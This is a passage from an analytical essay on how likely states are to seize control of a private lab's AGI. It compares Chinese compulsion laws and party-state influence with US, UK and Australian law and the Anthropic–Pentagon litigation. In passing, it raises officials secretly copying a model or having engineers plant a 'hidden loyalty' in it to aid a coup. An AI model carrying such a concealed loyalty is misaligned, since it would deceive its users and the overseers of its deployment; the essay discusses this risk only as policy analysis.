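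Critics of the narrow reading have produced few confirmed cases, but that offers little reassurance. A company that complied with an order under Article 7 would have to keep it secret, and one that successfully refused would also have good reason to stay quiet. The public record would therefore look much the same whether the agencies used Article 7 every week or hardly ever.

### Why courts matter more than the wording

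Suppose the Ministry of State Security asks a lab for a version of its AGI that will help officials identify disloyal army officers. The lab's lawyers follow Daum's reading of Article 7 and advise it to refuse, because the request has no foreign connection. State security officers could call the refusal obstruction and detain the chief executive for 15 days. The internet regulator could also find banned content in the lab's chatbot and suspend its licence. The lawyers might be right about Article 7, but their reading would protect the lab only if an independent court could enforce it.

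The Communist Party controls China's courts and directs its security services, so a company has no independent court in which to challenge their demands. Article 2 of the Counter-Espionage Law places counter-espionage work under the "centralized and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee. Carlsson concludes that companies find it hard to resist official demands because of custom and the basic distribution of power, not because of any particular statute. On this view, the intelligence law changed little for Chinese citizens because it confirmed a duty that already existed in practice. Daum, on the other side of the dispute, also accepts that a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever Article 7 of that law means.

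If the legislature repealed Article 7, officials could still use the other laws, the licensing system and informal pressure. If a country with independent courts adopted Article 7 word for word, companies there would have a protection that Chinese companies lack, because they could ask a judge to decide what "necessary" assistance meant, and the ruling would bind the government in later cases.

Judges are especially important when the people who might misuse AGI are the rulers. China's intelligence law makes clear that the security agencies support Party rule, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. A lab that refused to help the Party's leaders entrench themselves would therefore be resisting one of the law's purposes, and could hardly expect the law's limits to protect it.

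The wording still has some influence. A broad statute gives junior officials the confidence to make demands without asking their superiors and gives managers an excuse to comply. It also makes foreigners less willing to trust Chinese companies, as The Cipher Brief points out.

### Seizing private assets in a crisis

The laws described so far mostly compel a company to help. A revised National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 1 October 2026, may let the government take what the company owns. The Institute for the Study of War notes that the government can now "expropriate" private property, while the earlier law allowed it only to requisition civilian assets. Expropriation suggests more lasting control than requisition. The government can invoke the new law in response to a direct threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests", so the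 law probably also applies in situations short of war.

AI companies are among the draft law's intended targets. According to Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, the version that legislators published in April would expand the existing duties to stockpile and supply strategic goods to cover data and software. It would also promote common technical standards so that the armed forces could quickly use civilian technology. Hoffman concludes that a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 has become an asset that the state can mobilise, whatever its developers intended.

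Nobody has yet used the new powers on an AI lab. But AGI would affect security and economic development so strongly that its arrival might itself count as grounds for mobilisation, particularly if an American lab seemed about to build it first.

### What this implies for the takeover chance

The takeover chance, q, is the probability that the state tries to gain control of a private company's AGI times the probability that it succeeds if it tries. Chinese law mainly affects the second probability, which is probably very close to 1 while the company's people and computers are in China. The company has no reliable legal way to refuse, and it could escape state control only by leaving the country, which the government can also restrict. An AGI might help the company hide its work or resist, but the company would have to start before officials understood what it had.

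It is harder to judge how likely the state is to try, and to try in time. The DeepSeek and Moonshot inquiry suggests that officials can overlook important activity for months, but they would have far more reason to watch a lab close to AGI.

This matters in the invented autocracy from the earlier comparison, where the state risk is 60% and the firm risk is 30%. Suppose the state would succeed in 98% of attempts. If it had a 90% chance of trying, q would be about 0.88, and leaving AGI with a private company would reduce the total risk from 60% to about 56%. If it had a 60% chance of trying, q would be about 0.59, and the total risk would fall to about 48%.

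A value of q around 0.9 or higher seems reasonable for China, because the government already treats AI as a strategic technology and is unlikely to ignore an AGI for long. The limits in Article 7 don't justify a much lower figure. A better argument for one is that officials would notice the AGI too late or choose not to intervene.

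## Whether a company in a liberal democracy can legally refuse the state

Democracies also have laws that force private companies to help the police, armed forces and intelligence services. Some are about as broad as China's, and several forbid companies to tell anyone about the orders they receive. The main difference is that democracies have independent courts. How much these courts help a company depends on when a judge hears the case and whether judges will overrule officials on national security.

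### What five laws allow

The same four questions apply to any compulsion law: who must comply, what officials can demand, what happens to those who refuse, and who reviews the demand.

| Law | Who must comply | What officials can demand | Penalty for refusing | Who reviews the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | Companies that can supply what national defence needs | Priority for government contracts; allocation of materials; business information | For wilful refusal, up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Federal courts, usually after officials have issued the order |
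| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (US, 2008) | Communications providers and many businesses with access to their equipment | Communications of foreigners abroad, and help in collecting them | Contempt of court | A special court that sits in secret and approves yearly programmes, not each target |
| All Writs Act (US, 1789) | Anyone whose help a federal court needs to carry out its orders | Reasonable technical help | Contempt of court | The judge who issues the order, then appeal courts |
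| Investigatory Powers Act (UK, 2016) | Telecommunications operators, including many online services | Interception, data retention, and technical changes such as removing the operator's own encryption | A court injunction | A judicial commissioner beforehand; a tribunal afterwards |
| Assistance and Access Act (Australia, 2018) | Communications providers, from phone networks to app developers | Use of an existing technical ability, or construction of a new one | About A$10 million for a company, at 2018 rates | For orders to build something, a technical expert and a retired judge if the company asks; courts on legality |

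The Defense Production Act matters most for AGI because it lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others. The regulations contain two exceptions an AI company might use. A supplier may reject an order for something it does not normally supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a model without safeguards is a new product, or that its ban on certain uses is a regular term. Officials would dispute both arguments, and there is little precedent for either. The Biden administration used the Act in 2023 only to make labs report on large training runs, and President Donald Trump revoked the order requiring those reports in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Congress renewed them in 2018 until September 2025, and their present scope depends on what it has done since.

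Section 702 gives officials access to data, not control over a company's technology, but its history shows that Congress can change the law after a company wins in court. In 2022 and 2023, two secret courts agreed with an unnamed company, reportedly a data-centre operator, that the law did not cover it. Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the law to cover many businesses with access to communications equipment. It renewed section 702 for two years at the same time, so the law also depends on later votes. If it lapses, orders already in force can continue until the court's yearly approval runs out.

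The British and Australian laws come closer to giving officials power over training, because both can require a company to build something. In 2024, Britain strengthened its law by barring companies from making certain changes to their systems while they contest an order. Australia does not let officials demand a "systemic weakness", one that would endanger users other than the target. In the law's early years, Australian police relied on voluntary requests and reported no orders to build new capabilities, so that limit remains largely untested.

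### Apple's two refusals

In February 2016 a federal magistrate used the All Writs Act to order Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write software that removed the limit on wrong passcode guesses. It publicly refused and asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the government could not force its engineers to weaken their own product. A magistrate in New York had meanwhile rejected a similar request in a drug case. The FBI then found another way into the San Bernardino phone and withdrew its request, so no appeals court ruled on whether the Act allowed such orders.

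The closest American precedent for ordering a lab to retrain its model is an order to write new software. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed judges to demand a company's help if this did not burden the company unreasonably, but that case concerned a telephone company and a simple device for recording dialled numbers. Retraining a frontier model would be a far heavier burden, though a government that believed an AGI could decide a war would also have a much stronger reason to demand it.

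In January 2025, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups that Apple could not read. The order reportedly covered users around the world. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain the next month and took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April, the tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep even the existence of the case secret. The American director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users.

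Apple avoided building the access that Britain wanted, but British users lost the stronger encryption anyway. Apple only had to withdraw one feature from one foreign market. A lab with staff and servers in Britain would find it harder to escape an order about its main model.

### Secret orders

Democracies differ least from autocracies on secrecy. British companies need the government's permission to disclose an order like the one Apple received, and unauthorised disclosure under the Australian law can lead to five years in prison. An engineer in either country who learned of a secret order to alter an AGI might therefore face a dilemma like that of an engineer in China, where intelligence law also requires silence.

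The public may not learn for years that a company has refused the state. Yahoo refused orders under the predecessor to section 702, and in 2008 the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in two secret courts and complied. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013, and the government did not release most of the court papers until 2014.

Nobody outside government can therefore count how often companies in democracies refuse, just as nobody can count how often Chinese companies comply. But in the Yahoo case, judges whom the government could not dismiss heard the company's arguments, and the unnamed company in the 2022 case won. These protections work better for ordinary surveillance than for AGI. If officials secretly obtained a copy of a model, or had engineers add a hidden loyalty to it, publication six years later might come too late to prevent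 a coup.

### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic happened largely in public, and Judge Rita Lin recounted its history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

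In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

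On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he warned, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a threat.

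Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. A day later the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

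The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, and Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but had safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Although OpenAI and Google were willing to supply the Pentagon, some of their employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

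### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said that such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested that officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure whether its product will work.

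The Pentagon also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an overseas operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael did not name any step Anthropic had taken to stop it.

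The government has a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that trains the army's AI could in principle give it a secret loyalty. But "all lawful uses" would mean, at least at first, whatever the government's lawyers considered lawful. The two uses Anthropic refused are also unusually relevant to a coup, because both could replace people who might disobey.

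### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each of the two laws had to be challenged in a different court. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. The 2010 law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description. The company had presented undisputed evidence that it could not view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon could also test each new version before using it.

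By then, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, and its own documents linked that distrust to Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for protected speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth also had no legal authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

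Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the case under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court upheld the designation under this law on 25 September by two votes to one. The Act's definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this did not require a hostile motive. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and its restrictions had stopped government users more than once.

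Lin had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it unimportant because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The majority also gave more weight to future versions of the model. The Pentagon could not keep using old models forever, so the majority treated Anthropic's remaining control over training as the security risk.

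The majority accepted that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract despite years of such advocacy, and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. The judges also held that any error in giving Anthropic notice was harmless, because the company later had a chance to object and failed to change Hegseth's mind. Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that they thought the president and the defence secretary, not judges, should weigh the risks of new technology.

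Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts by hostile actors, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives a similar warning about contractors in general, though CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the record of Congress's debates contradicts the majority's dictionary-based reading.

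Henderson's warning is persuasive because every AI developer shapes what its next model will refuse to do, so the majority's definition could cover any developer that insists on a limit the Pentagon dislikes. The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But they conflict directly on motive, since Lin found retaliation for speech and the majority found a contract dispute.

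Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

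### The price of saying no

Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the California case, it estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100%. More than a hundred business customers asked what the dispute meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. These are the company's own figures, but the government did not rebut them in Lin's court.

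Anthropic nonetheless kept operating, and the government's lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen. Lin attributed its resilience partly to the March injunction. Demand for its technology also helped. In April, during the dispute, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. A smaller contractor with one main customer might have given in before any judge ruled.

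The sanctions on Anthropic were also milder than compulsion. The Pentagon excluded the company but did not take its models or order its engineers to train a new one. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That works when competitors sell something similar. If one lab had the only AGI, officials would have much more reason to use the Defense Production Act, a threat they dropped in February.

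Timing would also matter more with AGI, because a company can recover lost contracts after it wins a case, but a court could hardly undo the government's knowledge of how to use an AGI it had already copied. Lin suspended the measures within 17 days of the lawsuit, but the appeals court refused in April to do the same. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. They did not give a final ruling until September.

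### A takeover chance for the United States

The Anthropic dispute suggests that the takeover chance, q, is clearly lower in the United States than in China. Anthropic refused a direct demand from the defence secretary, publicly criticised the government and persuaded a judge to stop some of the government's retaliation. None of the Chinese labs in the distillation inquiry publicly contested even a regulator's questions. The dispute is also a hard test of American institutions, because V-Dem had already stopped classifying the country as a liberal democracy.

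But Anthropic's success does not support a q as low as the 0.2 in the invented democracy. Suppose the American government had an 80% chance of trying to take control of a private AGI and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tried. Then q would be 0.4, and private control would be riskier than state control by 6 percentage points instead of 8. If courts upheld an order under the Defense Production Act as readily as the Washington judges upheld the designation, the chance of success might be 80%, which would raise q to 0.64 and reduce the gap to 3.6 points.

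A range of about 0.4 to 0.65 therefore seems reasonable for the United States, compared with 0.9 or more for China. The figure should be higher for a lab that accepts whatever terms officials propose, since the courts can protect only a company willing to sue. It should also be higher if officials can act in secret or need control for only a few weeks. A decision by the full appeals court in Anthropic's favour would lower the figure, but a first successful use of the Defense Production Act to make a lab retrain a model would raise it by more.

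## How the Chinese state steers AI labs through ownership, party committees and contracts

A Chinese lab has no reliable legal way to refuse the state, so the chance of a state takeover in China depends mostly on whether officials would notice an AGI and act in time. Officials get much of their information about a lab, and much of their everyday influence over it, from inside the company. Party members work there, government funds own shares, and state agencies buy its products and subsidise its computing power.

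Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argue in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that legal ownership reveals little about how much control the state has over a large Chinese company. Both private and state-owned companies depend on officials for market access and subsidies, and carry out government policy. In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that the state used to intervene mainly to make the economy grow, but that under Xi Jinping the Communist Party has put its own political survival first and extended its controls further into private business. If they are right, the Party would treat an AGI as a political security issue long before treating it as a product.

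### Party committees

A Party committee is a Communist Party organisation inside a company. The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and China's Company Law requires companies to make that organisation's activities possible. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, its role is narrower and includes promoting Party policy, encouraging the company to obey the law and leading the trade union. It has no general legal right to overrule the board or dismiss the chief executive.

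The Chinese Communist Party reported that 73% of private companies had Party organisations at the end of 2017, while a national survey in 2018 found them in about 48%. The gap may be partly because one organisation can cover several small companies. More than 90% of the 500 largest private companies had Party organisations, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have Party committees. Much less is known about committees in newer labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

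Research on ordinary private companies has linked Party organisations to more charitable giving and better employee benefits. These studies suggest that Party organisations have some influence over spending, though companies that welcome them may differ in other ways that help explain the results. The evidence that they hold formal power is weaker. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) examined the charters of listed companies after the Party began a campaign to write its role into them. Most state-owned companies complied, but only a small minority of private ones did.

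A Party committee can matter without much formal power. In 2018, regulators closed ByteDance's popular joke app, and the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for a product that conflicted with socialist core values. He promised to strengthen Party work in the company and to expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The threat came from the regulators, but strengthening Party work let the company show that it had changed.

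For AGI, a Party committee would probably matter most as a source of information for the Party. If a lab's engineers discovered that a new model could do most of their research, the chief executive would have trouble keeping this from the Party. The committee's secretary reports to a higher Party organisation, and any Party members among the engineers owe loyalty to the Party as well as to their employer.

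Few leaders of Chinese AI labs appear to be Party members. *Built and Owned* (2026), an ownership study by WireScreen, a company that traces Chinese corporate records, uses a February 2025 list of 52 leading people in Chinese AI. Only seven were identified as Party members, and they were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive.

### Board seats and golden shares

State investors can influence a company while owning far less than half its shares. Cheng and Lim's 2025 working paper, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, examined 15 companies that the government had named "AI National Champions". State ownership averaged 6.17% in December 2024, and ten of the companies had none. The sample includes Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, but not DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot.

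A minority stake can let a state investor advise on a company's strategy. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile agreed to take 15% of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, a stake that later fell to about 12%. In return, iFlytek created a strategic committee under its board to advise on research priorities and large investments. The subsidiary nominates at least one member. At the insurer Ping An, the Party secretary of a state investor with 5.29% of the shares sits on a similar committee. Ping An says it adopted all the committee members' suggestions in 2024. An investor with such a seat can learn about an important research programme and argue for changes to it, but the company still controls the budget.

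A golden share is a small stake, often 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto over investments and senior appointments. The Party proposed these shares for state media companies in 2013 and later extended the idea to internet platforms. Cheng and Lim note that a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China has bought them in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. State investors also took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, which let them appoint one of its three directors, an official with a background in propaganda.

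The Cyberspace Administration also licenses AI services, so a director who represents its fund has more influence than one vote would give them. But a golden share gives its holder a say only in the subsidiary that issued it. The Alibaba and Tencent shares are in media businesses, where the state's main concern is what people read and watch, and they may not let the state directly observe the teams that train models. ByteDance's state director is closer to the centre of the company.

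### Personal ties to leaders

Where the state owns no shares, it can still influence a company through its founder. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founder or controlling owner had formal ties to the party-state at 95 of China's 100 largest private companies. Tencent's Pony Ma, Baidu's Robin Li and JD.com's Liu Qiangdong have all held seats in China's legislature or its top advisory body.

These ties also give founders a way to influence policy. Baidu had invested heavily in driverless cars, and Li used an advisory seat to propose rules that would help them reach the market. Ma submitted more than 50 proposals to the legislature on subjects such as the digital economy. But the state can also withdraw the favours founders gain this way, which gives them a reason to do what it wants before it gives an order.

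### State money after DeepSeek's success

Before the chatbot boom, much state support for AI went to research. In *Ngor Luong Testimony*, Luong (2024) told a US congressional commission that national research programmes had directed money to AI, including six basic research projects on generative models. Government investors have since become much more active in companies. They made fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 but more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data reported by Fortune (2026). Chen (2026) calls Beijing "China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips" in a headline.

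DeepSeek had largely avoided this system. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with hedge fund profits and refused outside money for years. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that DeepSeek was part of a government-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou, so it was not wholly separate from the state. But few senior officials seem to have taken much notice of it before it released its R1 model on 20 January 2025.

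Liang joined a meeting with Premier Li Qiang that day. Four weeks later, Xi invited him to a meeting with China's best-known private business leaders. By March, officials in DeepSeek's home province were reportedly screening investors before they could meet its managers. The government also set up a national AI investment fund that January with about 60 billion yuan in capital.

The authorities then encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to R1 on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025. Its engineers could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from a Huawei team, and returned to Nvidia's for training. The episode suggests that officials could change a lab's technical plans without an order, but also that they gave way when the result was a worse model. It does not show that they chose what the model would learn,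 because it concerned hardware.

When DeepSeek first sought outside investors in spring 2026, Fortune and The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* reported that the state's main chip investment fund would lead the deal. But when DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June, the largest contribution came instead from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who supplied 20 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). Tencent put in 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital 3 billion each. The national AI fund supplied only 1 billion, about 2% of the total.

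The state fund invested directly and kept its vote. Tencent and the other commercial investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) put the company's value above 350 billion yuan, so the fund's stake was tiny. WireScreen calculates it at 0.28%, against 81.6% for Liang.

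The fund holds 0.28% of the shares, too few to outvote Liang. The stake is still useful to the state because a direct shareholder can attend meetings, inspect company records and ask questions that Liang would find awkward to ignore. The terms also suggest that Liang was able to deny votes to some of China's most powerful companies but was unable or unwilling to deny them to the state.

In October, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more from investors including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that registration records list Tencent and CATL again, along with the social media company Xiaohongshu and several financial firms. The records also list China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned.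 DeepSeek has not published the terms, so it is unclear whether the new state investors have voting rights.

The state is not the main financier of China's frontier labs. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* found that Chinese AI companies rely heavily on share sales and bank loans, and expects state-led investment to stay focused on chips. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that models and applications get less direct support from the state than hardware does. Bank loans are not entirely independent of the state, because it controls China's largest banks. But a lab that raises most of its money from Tencent or the stock market has more reason to fear losing its licence than losing a government grant.

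### Cheap computing power

Local governments provide much of the practical help. Cheng and Lim report that Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan ($68.6 million) a year for research and training AI models. Guizhou, a poor province with cool weather and plentiful hydropower, has attracted data centres with cheap land and electricity. It also gives companies vouchers for computing power.

Officials can attach conditions to this help. In late 2025, several provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used Nvidia chips. The national internet regulator had also told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. A company could turn down the electricity discount, but it could not safely ignore the regulator.

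Cities compete for AI companies, which gives the companies some bargaining power. Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis in 2022, before China had a national law on who was liable for their accidents, and Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024. Meituan began delivering meals by drone in Shenzhen in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator formally approved it. The Party considers economic results when it promotes local officials, so they gain from hosting successful companies. A city might therefore protect a promising lab from national rules, or delay reporting a worrying result to Beijing. It would be far less likely to protect a lab against an order from the Party's leaders, who decide those promotions.

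### Five labs compared

WireScreen traced the ownership of several Chinese labs as of 6 August 2026. The table combines WireScreen's figures with Cheng and Lim's data, company statements and the military purchasing records described below.

| Lab | Main owners | State money | Main customers | Reported military links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% of the Chinese company | National AI fund, 0.28% with a vote; two state telecoms companies joined in October | App users and developers worldwide | Four purchasing notices name its models |
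| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2%; listed in Hong Kong | Government bodies, 4.9%; Tsinghua University, 3.5% | Businesses, public bodies and developers | One purchasing notice; visits from a military cyber unit |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% of the Chinese company | Eighteen government bodies, 18.1% through funds | Chatbot users and developers | One purchasing notice |
| Alibaba | Stock-market investors; senior partners nominate most directors | No significant direct state stake; golden share in a media subsidiary | Cloud customers, online shoppers and city governments | Three purchasing notices; on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since June 2026 |
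| ByteDance | Global investors, about 60%; founders and staff, about 20% each | Golden share and board seat in its main Chinese subsidiary | Users of Douyin, TikTok and its Doubao chatbot | None in the same purchasing notices |

Moonshot has the largest state stake of the three start-ups, at 18.1%, but the state holds it indirectly. None of the 18 government bodies is among Moonshot's 13 direct shareholders, and WireScreen found them by tracing who owns the funds that invested in the company. The national pension fund has the largest holding, at 7.4%, and local offices have the smallest, at about 0.1% each. Investors in a fund usually leave the voting to its manager, so the state may have less say in Moonshot than in DeepSeek, where its stake is only 0.28%.

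Ownership percentages also don't show how much the companies depend on each other. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, and Alibaba has invested in Zhipu and Moonshot. Officials could therefore press a start-up through a larger investor that needs their goodwill for its many other businesses.

### How military-civil fusion works

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, companies and universities serve the armed forces, and the reverse. Purchasing records show something closer to a large market than to the single system the name suggests, in which the army can use any company's work.

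Georgetown's CSET has analysed these records in two studies. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI-related military contracts from 2020 and found many private companies among the suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) covered more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won the most work. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, which CSET calls nontraditional vendors. Most of them began business after 2010.

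These studies show that the army buys AI widely and that many young private companies want its business, but not that the army can make an unwilling company work for it. Many suppliers are small firms that sell software or integrate other companies' technology, and published notices leave out secret contracts.

The frontier labs feature in newer records that two US House committees collected. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of them:

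- In October 2024, a notice asked for Zhipu's models on a military office network.
- In January 2026, the military sought servers for a command system that could work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May, a project to develop software and AI agents named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models. They had to run on a network with no internet connection.
- On 2 July, the military sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support doctors' decisions.
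- On 10 July, a notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, where it would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. More importantly, all of these developers release open-weight models, which a military contractor can download and adapt without asking the developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers and told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. The Chinese army can likewise adapt Qwen without controlling Alibaba.

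A lab that built an AGI might well keep it closed, and the army would then need the lab's help or its servers to use it. Direct contact between a lab and the armed forces is therefore stronger evidence of a channel for control than a notice that names the lab's open-weight model. Zhipu is the clearest case. The committees reported that people associated with a cyber intelligence bureau of the People's Liberation Army had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

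### Two accounts of the labs' independence

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published these findings in November 2026. In their foreword, the Republican chairmen write that Chinese AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", citing state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. An annex covers state support in more detail. The chairmen also say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If it did, the state would be exercising one of the three powers that make up effective control.

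The committees had a reason to reach a stark conclusion, since they wanted Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and critical infrastructure. Their main subject was American companies' use of Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees relied on hearings, agency advisories, briefings from the American companies and classified briefings, which outsiders cannot check. These sources are better evidence of who uses a model than of who makes decisions inside a Chinese lab.

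Cheng and Lim reach a more moderate conclusion from company filings, contracts and a few interviews. They argue that the state usually leaves private managers in charge, and that local governments guide AI companies mainly with subsidies and flexible enforcement. They call this relationship collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic", but accept that public documents cannot reveal every channel of influence.

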